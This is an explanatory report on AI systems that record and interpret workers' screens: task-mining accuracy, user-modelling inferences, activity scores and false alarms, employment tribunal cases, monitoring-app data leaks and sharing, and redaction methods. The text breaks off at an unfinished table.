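In the second stage, TMI assigns activities to tasks one at a time. It keeps a short summary of each task and a few recurring identifiers, such as names, files or web addresses. Each activity joins the task it fits best or starts a new one. The identifiers matter most when a task moves between applications. If the clerk's message to Marta mentions Brandt or invoice 4471, the chat can join the invoice task even though it has nothing else in common with the activity in the accounting system. TMI prompts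 the model to group messages by subject rather than in a general communication task.

When the recording ends, the model reviews the whole list and merges tasks that share a goal, which repairs some of the splits caused by long interruptions. The instructions also allow it to absorb tiny one-off tasks into a larger task nearby. This keeps the list short, but the model could merge the dentist's appointment into the invoice task, and anyone using the result to measure time spent on invoices would then count the appointment too.

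The third stage builds two outlines of each task. The first is a tree of goals, for example "record the supplier's invoice" with "enter the details" and "resolve the difference in the amount" below it. The second describes the procedure using three building blocks: a sequence of steps, steps repeated for each item in a collection (a clerk enters five invoices in the same way), and steps repeated until some condition is met (a clerk keeps changing an amount until the warning disappears). It has no block for choices because a recording shows only the path the person took.

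Jiang and colleagues have the model make the two outlines separately and then merge them, because the two tend to have different errors. The tree of goals often splits a repeated procedure into several goals, and the procedure often misses a change of purpose. In the merging step, evidence from the procedure moved the boundaries of 64.5% of the goals. A rule-based program also checks that every activity appears in both outlines and sends violations back to the model for repair. No stage can recover the phone call to Brandt, so the finished outline would probably show that the clerk resolved the difference but not how the clerk learned the right amount.

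### Separating shuffled tasks

To test the second stage, Jiang and colleagues needed recordings in which they knew which task each activity belonged to. They used 38 sessions, totaling 42.8 hours, from an earlier study of human and AI work that two of them had co-written. Each session contains one assigned task, and the sessions cover 15 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers made 126 composite recordings. For each one, they took between 2 and 15 sessions, cut each session into two, three or four pieces, and shuffled the pieces together.

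They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. It looks at pairs of items and asks whether both divisions put them together. Because some pairs will match by luck, it subtracts the number expected by chance:

adjusted Rand index = (index − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Suppose activities a, b and c belong to an invoice, and d, e and f belong to a monthly report. The software puts a and b in one group and c, d, e and f in another, so it has misplaced only c. The six activities form 15 pairs. The true division puts 6 pairs together and the software's division puts 7 together, and 4 of these pairs are the same (ab, de, df and ef). The number expected by chance is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the maximum is the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5. The score is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. A perfect match scores 1 and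 random grouping scores about 0.

TMI averaged 0.974, and 0.968 when the researchers cut every session into four pieces. Its count of the tasks was off by about 0.5 on average. The tasks were not easy to tell apart by their software, since 70.4% of the task pairs in the composites shared an application, even excluding browsers and system tools.

The composites were much simpler than a working day in other ways. Cutting an average session into two to four pieces gives stretches of about 17 to 34 minutes, and the researchers required each piece to contain at least ten activities. The clerk's two-minute appointment would fall far below that minimum, and Meyer and colleagues describe people as switching tasks every few minutes. The shuffled pieces also broke off at random points, whereas people who interrupt themselves may leave a note or quickly check where they were on returning. Most importantly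 for office work, no composite contained the same task twice, but a clerk may process twenty invoices in a day using the same screens and steps, with only the supplier's name and a number to tell them apart. Two of the identifiers TMI relies on would remain, but nobody has measured whether they are enough.

Jiang and colleagues checked 1,000 predicted boundaries by hand and found 68 cases in which TMI had treated part of a labeled task as a separate task. In about a third of these, the participant had switched to something personal. TMI was arguably right to separate this activity, but it counted as a mistake because the whole session was labeled as the assigned task.

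Labelled recordings of ordinary, unassigned work are rare and small. In *Data Collection of Real-Life Knowledge Work in Context*, Bakhshizadeh, Jilek and colleagues (2024) recorded eight students at a German university from late May to early July 2023. The students named their own contexts and selected the current one in a sidebar as they worked. They later reviewed their sessions and marked those that had been distractions. The resulting public dataset, RLKWiC, contains more than 61,000 events in 56 contexts.

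Testing TMI on RLKWiC would be difficult because the dataset holds window titles, web pages and clipboard events but no screenshots, which TMI needs. Its labels also contain errors, because the students sometimes forgot to change the context. Some contexts are very broad, and one covers an entire university course, with 1,240 events. A system that split that course into lectures, exercises and exam preparation would be marked wrong, even though its grouping would be more useful.

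### Scoring the descriptions

A task also needs the right name and the right steps. To check these, Jiang and colleagues ran TMI on the 38 original sessions, unshuffled. Two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then assessed whether the tasks TMI found included the assigned one and whether each step in the outline accurately summarised what had happened. For comparison, the judges also scored the steps from an existing tool that summarises a recording as a series of phases, and from GPT-5.4 when it had to write the whole outline in one go.

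| What was scored | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task found, TMI | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Accurate steps, TMI | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Accurate steps, TMI with both outlines made in a single pass | 56.0% | 87.3% |
| Accurate steps, existing summary tool | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Accurate steps, GPT-5.4 in one go | 23.4% | 47.8% |

The task match is good under both judges, at 36 (94.7%) and 34 (89.5%) of the 38 sessions. Three repeat runs of the whole system averaged 91.2% and 90.4%.

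The judges agree much less about the steps. Both put TMI first, but it is about two and a half times as accurate as the summary tool when GPT-5.5 is the judge and only 1.3 times as accurate when Claude Sonnet 5 is. The same 38 summaries scored 30.3% with GPT-5.5 and 68.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. Making the two outlines separately adds almost 19 percentage points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but only half a point with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 is not stricter across the board, because it gave higher scores than Claude Sonnet 5 for the task match.

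Two people scored a sample of TMI's outlines from 20 sessions. They gave the same verdict in 85% of cases, but most verdicts were positive, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. On the accuracy of steps, both AI judges' scores fell between those of the two people, which gives the judges some support. But the published human scores cover only TMI's outlines, so they can't be used to tell which judge was right about the summary tool. The advantage over existing tools is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. The 74.9% comes from one judge on one run. In the repeat runs, GPT-5.5 gave an average of 69.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 90.1%.

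GPT-5.5 accepted 79.9% of the steps in stretches where people worked straight through, but only 66.7% where they were correcting errors or searching. About 24% of all steps included a detail that was absent from the recording, and this rose to about 36% in stretches with error correction. The clerk's half-hour was mostly a correction, so it probably belongs with the harder cases. A manager who wanted to know why an invoice took 25 minutes would therefore be relying on TMI's descriptions where they are least reliable.

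The mistakes also came in clusters. When TMI defined a goal too broadly or too narrowly, 83% of the smaller goals beneath it also failed, compared with 24% when the larger goal was sound. Most outlines could therefore be largely right while a few were almost entirely wrong. In one of the 38 sessions, TMI misidentified the task and so got most of the outline wrong.

Imperfect outlines can still be useful for teaching AI agents. Jiang and colleagues turned the outlines into written instructions for a small model, GPT-5 mini, and tested it on new tasks of the same kinds. It completed 18.6% of them, compared with 14.3% using the best alternative source of instructions and 8.6% with no instructions. The paper's abstract describes the gain over the best alternative as a 30% improvement, which amounts to about four more tasks in every hundred.

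Jiang and colleagues used recordings with their content intact, but they advise anyone who applies the method to raw recordings to redact private information first. They did not test how redaction affects accuracy. It could make all these results considerably worse, because TMI uses names, file names and web addresses to link the parts of a task across applications. With "Brandt" and "4471" blacked out, little would remain to connect the clerk's chat with Marta to the invoice.

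## Drawing conclusions about the worker

Even if a system correctly reconstructs the clerk's 25 minutes on Brandt's invoice, a manager can't tell from this whether the clerk works well. A colleague who posted the invoice in five minutes with the wrong amount would have been faster but done a worse job. To call the clerk slow, distracted or idle, a person or program has to add something that is not in the recording, such as a view of how long an invoice should take, a reason for the seven minutes without input, or a guess at what the clerk was thinking.

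### Statements with a confidence score

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe software that turns a person's computer use into sentences about that person, each with a confidence score. They call the result a General User Model (GUM). Some sentences are plain facts, such as where the person works, and others are judgements, such as that the person is struggling with a task. The researchers built GUM for assistants that serve the user, recommend running it on the user's own computer or private server, and list surveillance among the risks. But nothing in the method would stop an employer from applying it to screenshots of staff.

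The recorder takes a screenshot when the person clicks or types. A vision-language model transcribes what changed and describes what the person did across up to ten frames. After a privacy filter removes some of this material, a text-only model, Llama 3.3, explains what the rest suggests about the person and condenses the explanation into one sentence. It also gives that sentence a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the software converts to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers ask the model for this score directly because the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words are often too high.

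Later evidence can change a statement. When a new statement arrives, the software searches for earlier ones on the same subject, and the model rewrites them all together and scores them again. Contradictory evidence can lower a statement's score. A statement whose score falls to zero stays in storage, but searches no longer return it by default.

The paper's worked example shows how a description can become a judgement. From screenshots of someone switching between a draft and a video, the software wrote "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It later wrote, also with a confidence of 6, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and scored it 10. The merged statement made a stronger claim than either original and received a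 higher score, though it was based on only two episodes. The paper's first author admits to the habit, and the software keeps the supporting observations with each statement, so a careful reader could check them. A manager who saw only the final statement would not know how little evidence supported it.

### What the 76% and the 0.17 measure

The best-known accuracy figures for GUM come from email, not screenshots. Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly from an academic institution. Each exported the last 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox, and the software processed them in order. Participants then judged the accuracy of 30 statements about themselves, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They marked 76.15% of the full system's statements as accurate, compared with 74% and 73% for the reduced versions, so searching for and revising old statements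 did not make the statements noticeably more accurate.

It did improve the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of statements, pᵢ is the confidence in statement i, and yᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0. Two statements about the clerk might work out like this:

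- "Processes supplier invoices", confidence 0.9, true: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- "Is easily distracted", confidence 0.6, false: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The Brier score for the pair is the average, 0.185.

The full system scored 0.17, and the version that could not search its older statements scored 0.36. A program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. If 76% of the statements are true, one that always gave 0.76 would score about 0.18. Taken at face value, GUM's confidence scores were only slightly more informative than giving every statement that same confidence.

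The confidence scores were most useful at the maximum, where participants judged every statement accurate. Nearly all the error came from true statements with low scores. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, because an overconfident system may wrongly presume to know what somebody wants. However, the software also drew a wrong statement about one participant's interests from a phishing email and gave it a fairly high score.

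### Five people's screens

Shaikh and colleagues tested GUM on screenshots in a separate five-day deployment. Because of the risks, they limited it to five people, all of whom the researchers knew directly or through an acquaintance. The participants marked 79% of the sampled statements as accurate, about the same as for email. The Brier score was 0.28.

The paper describes this result as calibrated too, but 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by answering 0.5 every time. Answering 0.79 every time would have given about 0.17. The errors again came from scores that were too low, so the scores might still have ranked the statements sensibly, but anyone using them as probabilities would have been misled.

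The 79% also covers both facts about people's work and judgements about their feelings or ability, so a manager can't use it to work out how often the judgements are right. Participants were unsurprised to read that they worked in civil engineering research or for a particular company. The software also wrote that one was unhappy with their job and another was struggling to fix bugs. The participants marked these statements as correct, but found it harder to work out where they had come from. One called such statements judgemental, and another would have hidden the ones about ability even if they were true.

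In both tests, the people the system described judged whether its descriptions were true. That is probably the best available way to check a conclusion like "unhappy with their job" in a private study, but it would not work in a company, where employees have an obvious reason to deny being unhappy. A manager would also not easily notice the system's other mistakes, which included naming applications the user did not have and connecting unrelated statements.

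### From behaviour to motives

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system that infers why people do what they do. The system collects observations with GUM's screen recorder. A language model then groups one day's observations by recurring patterns and contradictions, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind the behavior in each group. It repeats the process on the insights from several days to find which ones last.

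One observation can support several conclusions. In the paper's example, a person who juggles administrative tasks may be taking on too much if they have also volunteered for extra duties, or procrastinating if they have left more important work unfinished. A supervisor would respond very differently to these two conclusions, and the choice between them depends on what else the recorder happened to capture.

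Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves, half from Behavior Latticing and half from GUM. They gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | Behavior Latticing | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| It reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |

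Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper but no less accurate, because the gap in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time. The result is weak evidence of a difference and even weaker evidence of equal accuracy, particularly with nine participants. The researchers had expected some loss of accuracy, since interpreting behaviour is riskier than reporting it.

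Asking people whether they agree with an inference is also a lenient test of its accuracy, because people readily accept broad descriptions of their personality as true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Participants in the GUM studies more than once compared its output to an online personality quiz, and one thought people should use it instead of zodiac signs. One Behavior Latticing insight, "Is motivated by observing peers' progress", would fit many office workers.

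Errors like those Zhao and colleagues report would hurt a worker in an appraisal. The system wrongly concluded that one participant browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work. The clerk's dentist's appointment, made while dealing with a problem invoice, would invite the same conclusion. The system also concluded that another participant's cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed, but did not consider the tension a problem. A third found several insights skewed because she had been recorded during her spring break.

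In a second study with 12 other people, the insights made an AI assistant more helpful. Participants rated how well its proposed actions met their underlying needs at 4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for an assistant that knew only the context of the task. They rated both assistants 4.87 for immediate usefulness. A mistaken insight does little harm in this setting because the user can ignore the suggestion, but a worker doesn't have that option once the insight has gone into a manager's report.

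### Predicting what someone will do next

If software could predict a person's next actions, an employer might treat departures from the prediction as a sign that something was wrong. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions using screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over four weeks in March and April 2021. A vision-language model converted the 1.9 million images into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. For each person, the researchers trained a model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. Each model received 16 consecutive actions and had to predict the next eight.

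Another AI model compared each prediction with what had happened and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant roughly the right activities with some wrong details. Only 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5, rising to 25.9% among the most confident tenth of predictions. Each person's average score ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two people with the highest average used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys.

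Entering invoices all day may be closer to filling in surveys than to ordinary phone use, so some office jobs would probably be more predictable than these figures suggest. For most people, though, monitoring software that flagged every departure from the prediction would flag most of what they did. The record of what people did was also uncertain, because an AI model had described their actions from images alone. When the researchers checked this method on computer recordings, the model's descriptions scored 0.60 for similarity to human ones, and 0.70 when it also had the clicks and key presses.

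### How an activity score is built

Commercial monitoring software usually gives managers an activity score, a number computed from keyboard and mouse activity, the applications used or the tasks the software recognises. Managers read the score as a sign of effort or productivity.

A typical case comes from France, where the data protection authority, CNIL, fined a small real estate company €40,000 in December 2024 for excessive surveillance. The company had installed software called Time Doctor on remote employees' computers, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France*. The software recorded any period longer than 3 to 15 minutes in which an employee did not touch the keyboard or mouse, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). It also took regular screenshots and counted the time staff spent on websites the company had already classed as productive or non-productive, according to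 the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Both the timer and the list depend on settings that somebody chooses. Suppose a program takes the 25 minutes the clerk needed for Brandt's invoice, subtracts idle and non-productive time, and divides the rest by 25. The clerk made no input during the seven-minute call to the supplier and spent two minutes on the booking site.

| Idle timer | Booking site counts as | Productive minutes | Score |
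|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | non-productive | 16 | 64% |
| 3 minutes | productive | 18 | 72% |
| 15 minutes | non-productive | 23 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | productive | 25 | 100% |

The clerk worked for 23 of the 25 minutes, so the correct figure is 92%. The 15-minute timer produces that figure by luck, since it would produce the same one if the clerk had left the desk for the seven minutes. A shorter timer would detect that absence but would also undercount the work of people who make phone calls.

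A vision-language model can replace the list of websites and avoid the crudest mistakes, because it can read the screenshot and tell the dentist's booking page from Brandt's website. But during the phone call the model would get the same picture of an invoice form over and over, and could detect only that nothing had changed. If the score counts actions, errors in recognising them, such as missed formatting changes, also affect the score. Somebody still has to define "productive" in the model's instructions or leave the model to apply its own unwritten standard.

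Validating an activity score would take two tests. The first would check whether people were really idle when the software marked them idle, which requires an independent observer to record what they were doing, as in the study by Meyer and colleagues. The second would check whether people with higher scores produce more or better work. The studies of GUM and Behavior Latticing include neither test, because their participants judged sentences about themselves. An employer would need both tests from the vendor, with separate results for different jobs, because an idle timer that suits data entry may fail badly for people who negotiate by phone.

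### Why half the flags can be wrong

A fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose two weeks of one person's work is divided into about 1,000 five-minute intervals, and the person is idle in 50 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the idle intervals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 45 idle intervals and about 48 others.

| | Truly idle | Working | Total |
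|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902 | 907 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 93 flags, 45 are correct and about 48 are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector is right about nearly 95% of all intervals, but a program that never flagged anybody would also be right 95% of the time. The manager's report would show 7 hours and 45 minutes of idle time when the true figure is 4 hours and 10 minutes.

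The less often a worker is idle, the larger the share of their flags that would be wrong. For a worker who was idle in 200 of the intervals, the same detector would produce 180 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. For a worker who was idle in only ten, it would produce nine correct flags and about 50 wrong ones.

An idle timer makes more errors in some situations than in others, so a manager can't compare colleagues as if they all collected a similar number of false flags. If the clerk handles all the disputed invoices and so spends more time on the phone, the timer might wrongly flag 15% of the clerk's working intervals. That would be about 142 false flags, three times as many as a colleague with simple invoices would get. Recording for longer doesn't help, because the difference would recur every month and look more convincing each time.

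Reading on paper and thinking cause the same problem as phone calls. Shaikh and colleagues' participants also noticed that nothing they did on their phones reached the model. Timers can also make the opposite error and count breaks as work. Scientific American reports that some employees get around them by tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch.

The quality of the work is often just as hard to see. The clerk's invoice gave a hint, because the warning about the purchase order disappeared once the amount was right, but most work has no such warning. Someone typing a contract looks equally busy whether a clause is well or badly chosen, and the difference may not matter until a dispute years later.

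An employer can remove many false flags by checking them against phone records and calendars, or by asking the employee. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, told Scientific American that managers still need "human insight and conversations" to put monitoring data in context.

### Disputes over the records

Two accountants, one in Canada and one in England, lost their jobs after their employers analysed computer records. The records supported the employer's conclusions in one case but not in the other.

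*Besse v. Reach CPA Inc* (2023), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns Karlee Besse, who worked from home for Reach CPA, a firm in British Columbia. In February 2022 Reach installed a time-tracking program, TimeCamp, on Besse's laptop. In March it became suspicious of a timesheet entry for a file that Besse had not worked on, and compared all the timesheets from about a month with the TimeCamp data. The timesheets included 50.76 hours, or roughly two hours per working day, that did not match any recorded work. Reach dismissed Besse, who claimed C$5,000 for wrongful dismissal and unpaid wages.

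Besse objected that TimeCamp was hard to use and did not separate work from personal use. The tribunal rejected this after seeing videos of how the program worked. TimeCamp automatically logged which files and services were open and for how long, and Reach then sorted them into work and personal. Besse did not dispute the sorting. She also said she had done much of the work on paper copies, which the program could not record. Reach replied that its log showed she had printed too little for that, and that she would eventually have had to enter the results into its software. The tribunal found no evidence that she had. It dismissed her claim and ordered her to pay C$2,756.89, of which C$1,506.34 was for the unaccounted hours.

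This is a good example of the employer's case for such records. Reach could not see Besse working, and without the log's dated entries it would have had only a manager's impression. It compared two records of the same hours, one of which Besse had written, and checked her explanation against a third, rather than relying on an activity score. It also started from a specific suspicion, which makes a match far more likely to be real than a flag from scanning a whole workforce.

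But the case is weak evidence of TimeCamp's accuracy. Besse had admitted to the firm that she had recorded time on files she hadn't worked on, but later told the tribunal she had only said what she thought her manager wanted to hear. She had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions. The log could show that she hadn't opened certain files, but the figure of 50.76 hours also assumes that she did no work away from the screen. The tribunal accepted this mainly because she could not show that she had done any.

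An Australian worker who at first did not contest the employer's allegations lost a case over working from home. Employment Law Worldview, a law blog, concluded from the decision that the country's Fair Work Commission will rely on monitoring evidence that is detailed, objective and internally consistent.

*Miss A Lanuszka v Accountancy MK Services Limited*, a July 2025 judgment of the Employment Tribunals in England, concerns the only full-time employee of a small accountancy firm. The firm's director installed monitoring software on Lanuszka's computer and analysed her use of it on two days in July 2023. The firm classed 1 hour and 24 minutes of the 2 hours and 33 minutes of use as personal, and dismissed her at the end of the month. Lanuszka contested the records item by item.

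Lanuszka accepted that some of her computer use was personal, including a property website and online shopping. But one website that the firm had counted as personal was for planning work, and others were for training in Excel and presentations. She said the National Lottery page might have been a pop-up advert. The tribunal found that a large proportion of the "personal" time was for work, that the firm allowed personal use of the computer, and that it had never asked her for an explanation.

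The firm also lost for reasons other than the records. The tribunal decided that the director had really wanted to dismiss Lanuszka before she reached two years' service, when she would gain the right to claim unfair dismissal, but had miscounted the years. It also concluded that the director had written a diary of supposed performance problems after the event. The tribunal awarded Lanuszka £14,120.41.

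The log helped Lanuszka more than it helped the firm because it listed the individual websites, and she could explain each one. An activity score would have reduced the same two days to "45% productive", with no list of websites for her to explain.

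## What the recordings expose and how exposure can be limited

Brandt's invoice probably showed the firm's bank details, and the booking site showed a dentist's name and an appointment time. Screenshots would have stored all of this, though none of it helps an employer learn how the clerk posts invoices.

### What else is on the screen

Passwords are the most obvious risk. Login forms usually hide them behind dots, so a screenshot does not show them, but a keystroke log records the keys. People also send each other passwords in chats and emails. Medical information appears when somebody books an appointment or sends in a sick note. Employees on work visas may have to send scans of their passports and residence permits to the company's lawyers, often from the work computer. A worker may also write to a union representative about a manager who can open the recordings.

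The usual advice is to keep private matters off work devices. In an Associated Press story by Bussewitz (2026), *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society says most people know this, but switching between phones is tedious and many don't expect any harm. The advice also doesn't protect customers and colleagues. Someone who answers complaints for an insurer has to view customers' addresses and medical histories all day. Those customers never agreed to the recording and have no easy way to find out about it.

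Stored screenshots can also leak. In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million images from the monitoring app WorkComposer in online storage that anyone could open. Over 200,000 people used the app, according to Slashdot's *Employee Monitoring App Leaks 21 Million Screenshots In Real Time*, and the images could show emails, internal chats, confidential documents and login pages. The leak amounts to about 105 images per user, or roughly one working day at one picture every five minutes, so the storage probably held a small part of what the app had recorded. Malwarebytes' *Employee monitoring app exposes users, leaks 21+ million screenshots* reports no sign that criminals found the images. It also mentions a leak of over 13 million screenshots, some showing emails and passwords, from a similar product called WebWork. Recordings can also reach the wrong people inside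 a company, as happened at Meta in 2026.

### From stored images to searchable text

The people in a collection of 21 million images used to have some protection because nobody would look through the images one by one. A vision-language model can transcribe them all, and anyone with access can then search the text for "pregnant", "union" or a colleague's name. The model can also combine details that reveal little on their own.

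In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can learn about a person from phone screenshots. They invented 50 people, planted 2,960 of their private details in screenshots from 16 apps, and gave the models sequences of about 11 screenshots. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, found 82.5% of the details according to the abstract, but 74.7% according to another passage. When filling in a profile of the person, it got up to 71% of the attributes right. It did better on attributes stated outright on screen (83%) than on those it had to infer, such as interests (59%).

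A language model wrote most of each invented person's attributes to fit together, such as an income that matched the occupation. Real people are less consistent, so their attributes may be harder to guess. However, GPT-5-mini did about as well on unmodified screenshots with naturally occurring private details, finding 81% of the details and getting 72% of the profile right.

People often fail to recognize this risk, so a worker who sees nothing private on the screen may well be wrong. Cen and colleagues showed 16 people the screenshots and asked how exposed each kind of information was. In 32% of the cases where participants saw little risk or weren't sure, models had correctly inferred the information.

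### Where nine monitoring products send worker data

Monitoring software can also pass data to companies that the employer never chose. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data*, Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested nine widely used products: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. They signed up for each product as an employer, created worker accounts and logged in as a worker. They intercepted the traffic with HTTP Toolkit, a program that shows what an application sends and to which address (Northeastern Global News, *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook*, 2026). They also read the companies' privacy policies.

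All nine products sent identifying data, such as names, email addresses and employers' names, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 such transfers, 76 from managers' accounts and 45 from workers' accounts, with Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising firm AppLovin among the recipients. The products also sent information about online activity, such as internet addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, between 14 and 54 per product. Only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their policies, and both lists were incomplete. Three products can track a worker's precise location even when the app is in the background.

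The measured figure is 145 domains, although a Northeastern University press release refers to "hundreds" of outside data brokers and technology companies. Some of the domains, such as google.com and googletagmanager.com, belong to the same company, and others belong to firms with an ordinary reason to receive data, such as the payment processor Stripe.

Two vendors disputed what the findings mean. Deputy's chief technology officer said the researchers had confused marketing cookies on the company's public website with its secure employee application. Stephanie Nguyen, who led the research, replied that they had followed a worker's path from the website through the login, and that personal information went out whenever anyone used the application. Feiner (2026) reports both statements in *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*. Time Doctor said that it shares no data from its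 monitoring features with the companies in question, according to *Bossware employer surveillance* (2026). The study does not contradict this, because the shared data it lists includes names, addresses and page visits, but no screenshots or keystrokes. The "pages visited" may be mostly pages of the monitoring service itself, since an embedded tracker normally reports only the page it sits on.

The investigation is good evidence that these products identify workers to advertisers, but it doesn't show that screen contents leave the employer's supplier. Email addresses alone can still cause harm, because data brokers sell services that match an address to a person's other records. The researchers warn of a "worker reputation economy" that could follow people from job to job, but they have not yet traced what the recipients do with the data.

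### When data serves a second purpose

An employer can also reuse its recordings for a new purpose. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, lists this "secondary use" among the privacy harms of monitoring. Suppose the clerk's company records two weeks of invoice work to decide which steps to automate, and the log shows 25 minutes for Brandt's invoice. A year later the company has to cut a job in the department, and someone uses the log to rank the clerks by minutes per invoice, which puts this clerk last. The log may not show that the clerk handled the disputed invoices, because nobody needed that fact to plan the automation.

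Bussewitz reports a case involving teaching software rather than a screen recorder. Arianna Anaya taught college writing, and students uploaded their essays, some about abuse, eating disorders or family trauma, to the college's learning system. An administrator was reading the essays and Anaya's comments on them, and a colleague printed out the comments and criticised Anaya's casual tone. The college did not renew Anaya's contract a few months later, though Anaya doesn't know why. A system for handing in homework had become a way to supervise the teacher, which also exposed students' private lives to the administrator.

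The surest way to prevent reuse of the recordings is to delete them. Once an analyst has worked out the steps of invoice entry, for example, the company can delete the images and the names and keep only the description of the steps. If it has to keep the recordings, it can deny access to managers and human-resources staff and agree in writing not to use them for discipline or redundancy. This protects employees less than deletion does, because later managers can withdraw the agreement unless a law or a union contract makes it binding.

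Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* proposes bans on selling or sharing worker data, on keeping it indefinitely and on collecting sensitive data, partly on the grounds that the alternative, "notice and consent", has failed "time and again". These bans would stop data from reaching outside companies and limit how much old data an employer holds, but they would not stop an employer from using last month's recording when dismissing a worker.

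### Permitted applications and redaction

The simplest technical safeguard is a list of permitted applications, so that the recorder runs only while one of them is in the foreground. If the clerk's employer permitted only email and the accounting system, the recorder would miss the dentist's appointment and the chat with Marta, but it would still record any private email. Nobody seems to have measured how much such lists reduce accuracy. In the clerk's log, the gap around the phone call would grow from seven minutes to nine and a half, and the chat that explains why the clerk made the call would be missing.

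Redaction removes private details from an image before the software stores or sends it. Cen and colleagues tested three kinds. Coarse masking covers private areas of the screen without first identifying individual elements. Element masking uses a small model to find each button, field and piece of text, and pixelates the private ones. Selective masking leaves a private element visible if the current task needs it. The table gives GPT-5-mini's success at extracting private information and the average share of actions that four AI phone agents still chose correctly.

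| Masking | Private details found | Profile attributes right | Agents' actions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 69.5% | 88.2% |
| Coarse | 69.1% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| Element | 53.8% | 45.1% | 72.5% |
| Selective | 57.1% | 47.2% | 80.9% |

Element masking is better than coarse masking on every measure, and selective masking protects privacy slightly less but lets agents perform much better. GPT-5-mini still found more than half of the private details under every method. The paper's abstract reports that masking cut profiling by up to 58% with a performance loss of only about 8%, but those numbers come from different methods, and the 58% comes from the weakest model tested. With selective masking, GPT-5-mini's profiling success fell by 32%.

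Screenshots from office computers are harder to redact than those from phones. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find the private regions that people had marked in 4,080 screenshots from phones and PCs. On average, the models found 52.9% of the regions on Android phones but only 13.5% on PCs, where screens are denser and contain more text. A region counted as found only if the model reproduced nearly all of its text and drew a box that closely matched the marked one. An oversized box would count as a miss even though it would have hidden the text, so real redaction might do better than 13.5%.

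Redaction is also harder than surveillance, because redaction software has to hide a diagnosis in every image where it appears, while profiling software needs to detect it only once. If a redactor catches 90% of private details and a diagnosis appears in ten images, the redactor will miss it in at least one image 65% of the time, assuming independent errors.

No one has measured how much redaction reduces software's accuracy in recognising a worker's past tasks, but the agent tests suggest that the loss could be large. When Wang and colleagues put black masks over private regions in phone screenshots, the accuracy of three large general-purpose models in locating the right place to click fell from about 97% to between 71% and 78%.

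Placeholders might reduce the loss. *CAPED* (2026) describes a redactor for phone agents that replaces each name with a label, such as PERSON_1, and keeps the layout of the screen. If the same label replaced "Brandt" in the chat and in the accounting system, software could still link the two. CAPED can also ask the user before revealing a masked area and hide it again after the action.

Pattern-matching rules can find a card number, but they can't recognise a message that is private because of who sent it. "Are you coming on Thursday?", for example, is harmless from a friend but sensitive from a union organiser. In *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), software on the user's side therefore checks stored rules about the task and the user, then decides whether to allow the content, mask it or ask the user before a screenshot is sent.

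### The audit module in General User Models

The privacy filter in GUM, software that writes statements about a person from their screen, also makes decisions by context. Shaikh and colleagues based this filter, the Audit module, on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor would violate those norms by telling a patient's employer about an illness the patient had disclosed to the doctor.

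In the paper's example, a computer science professor types a banking password into a financial website. The module searches GUM's existing statements about the professor. It finds statements that the professor is careful about sharing access credentials, has discussed privacy concerns with students and talks about money only with a spouse. A language model then uses these statements to answer five questions.

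| Question | Answer for the banking password |
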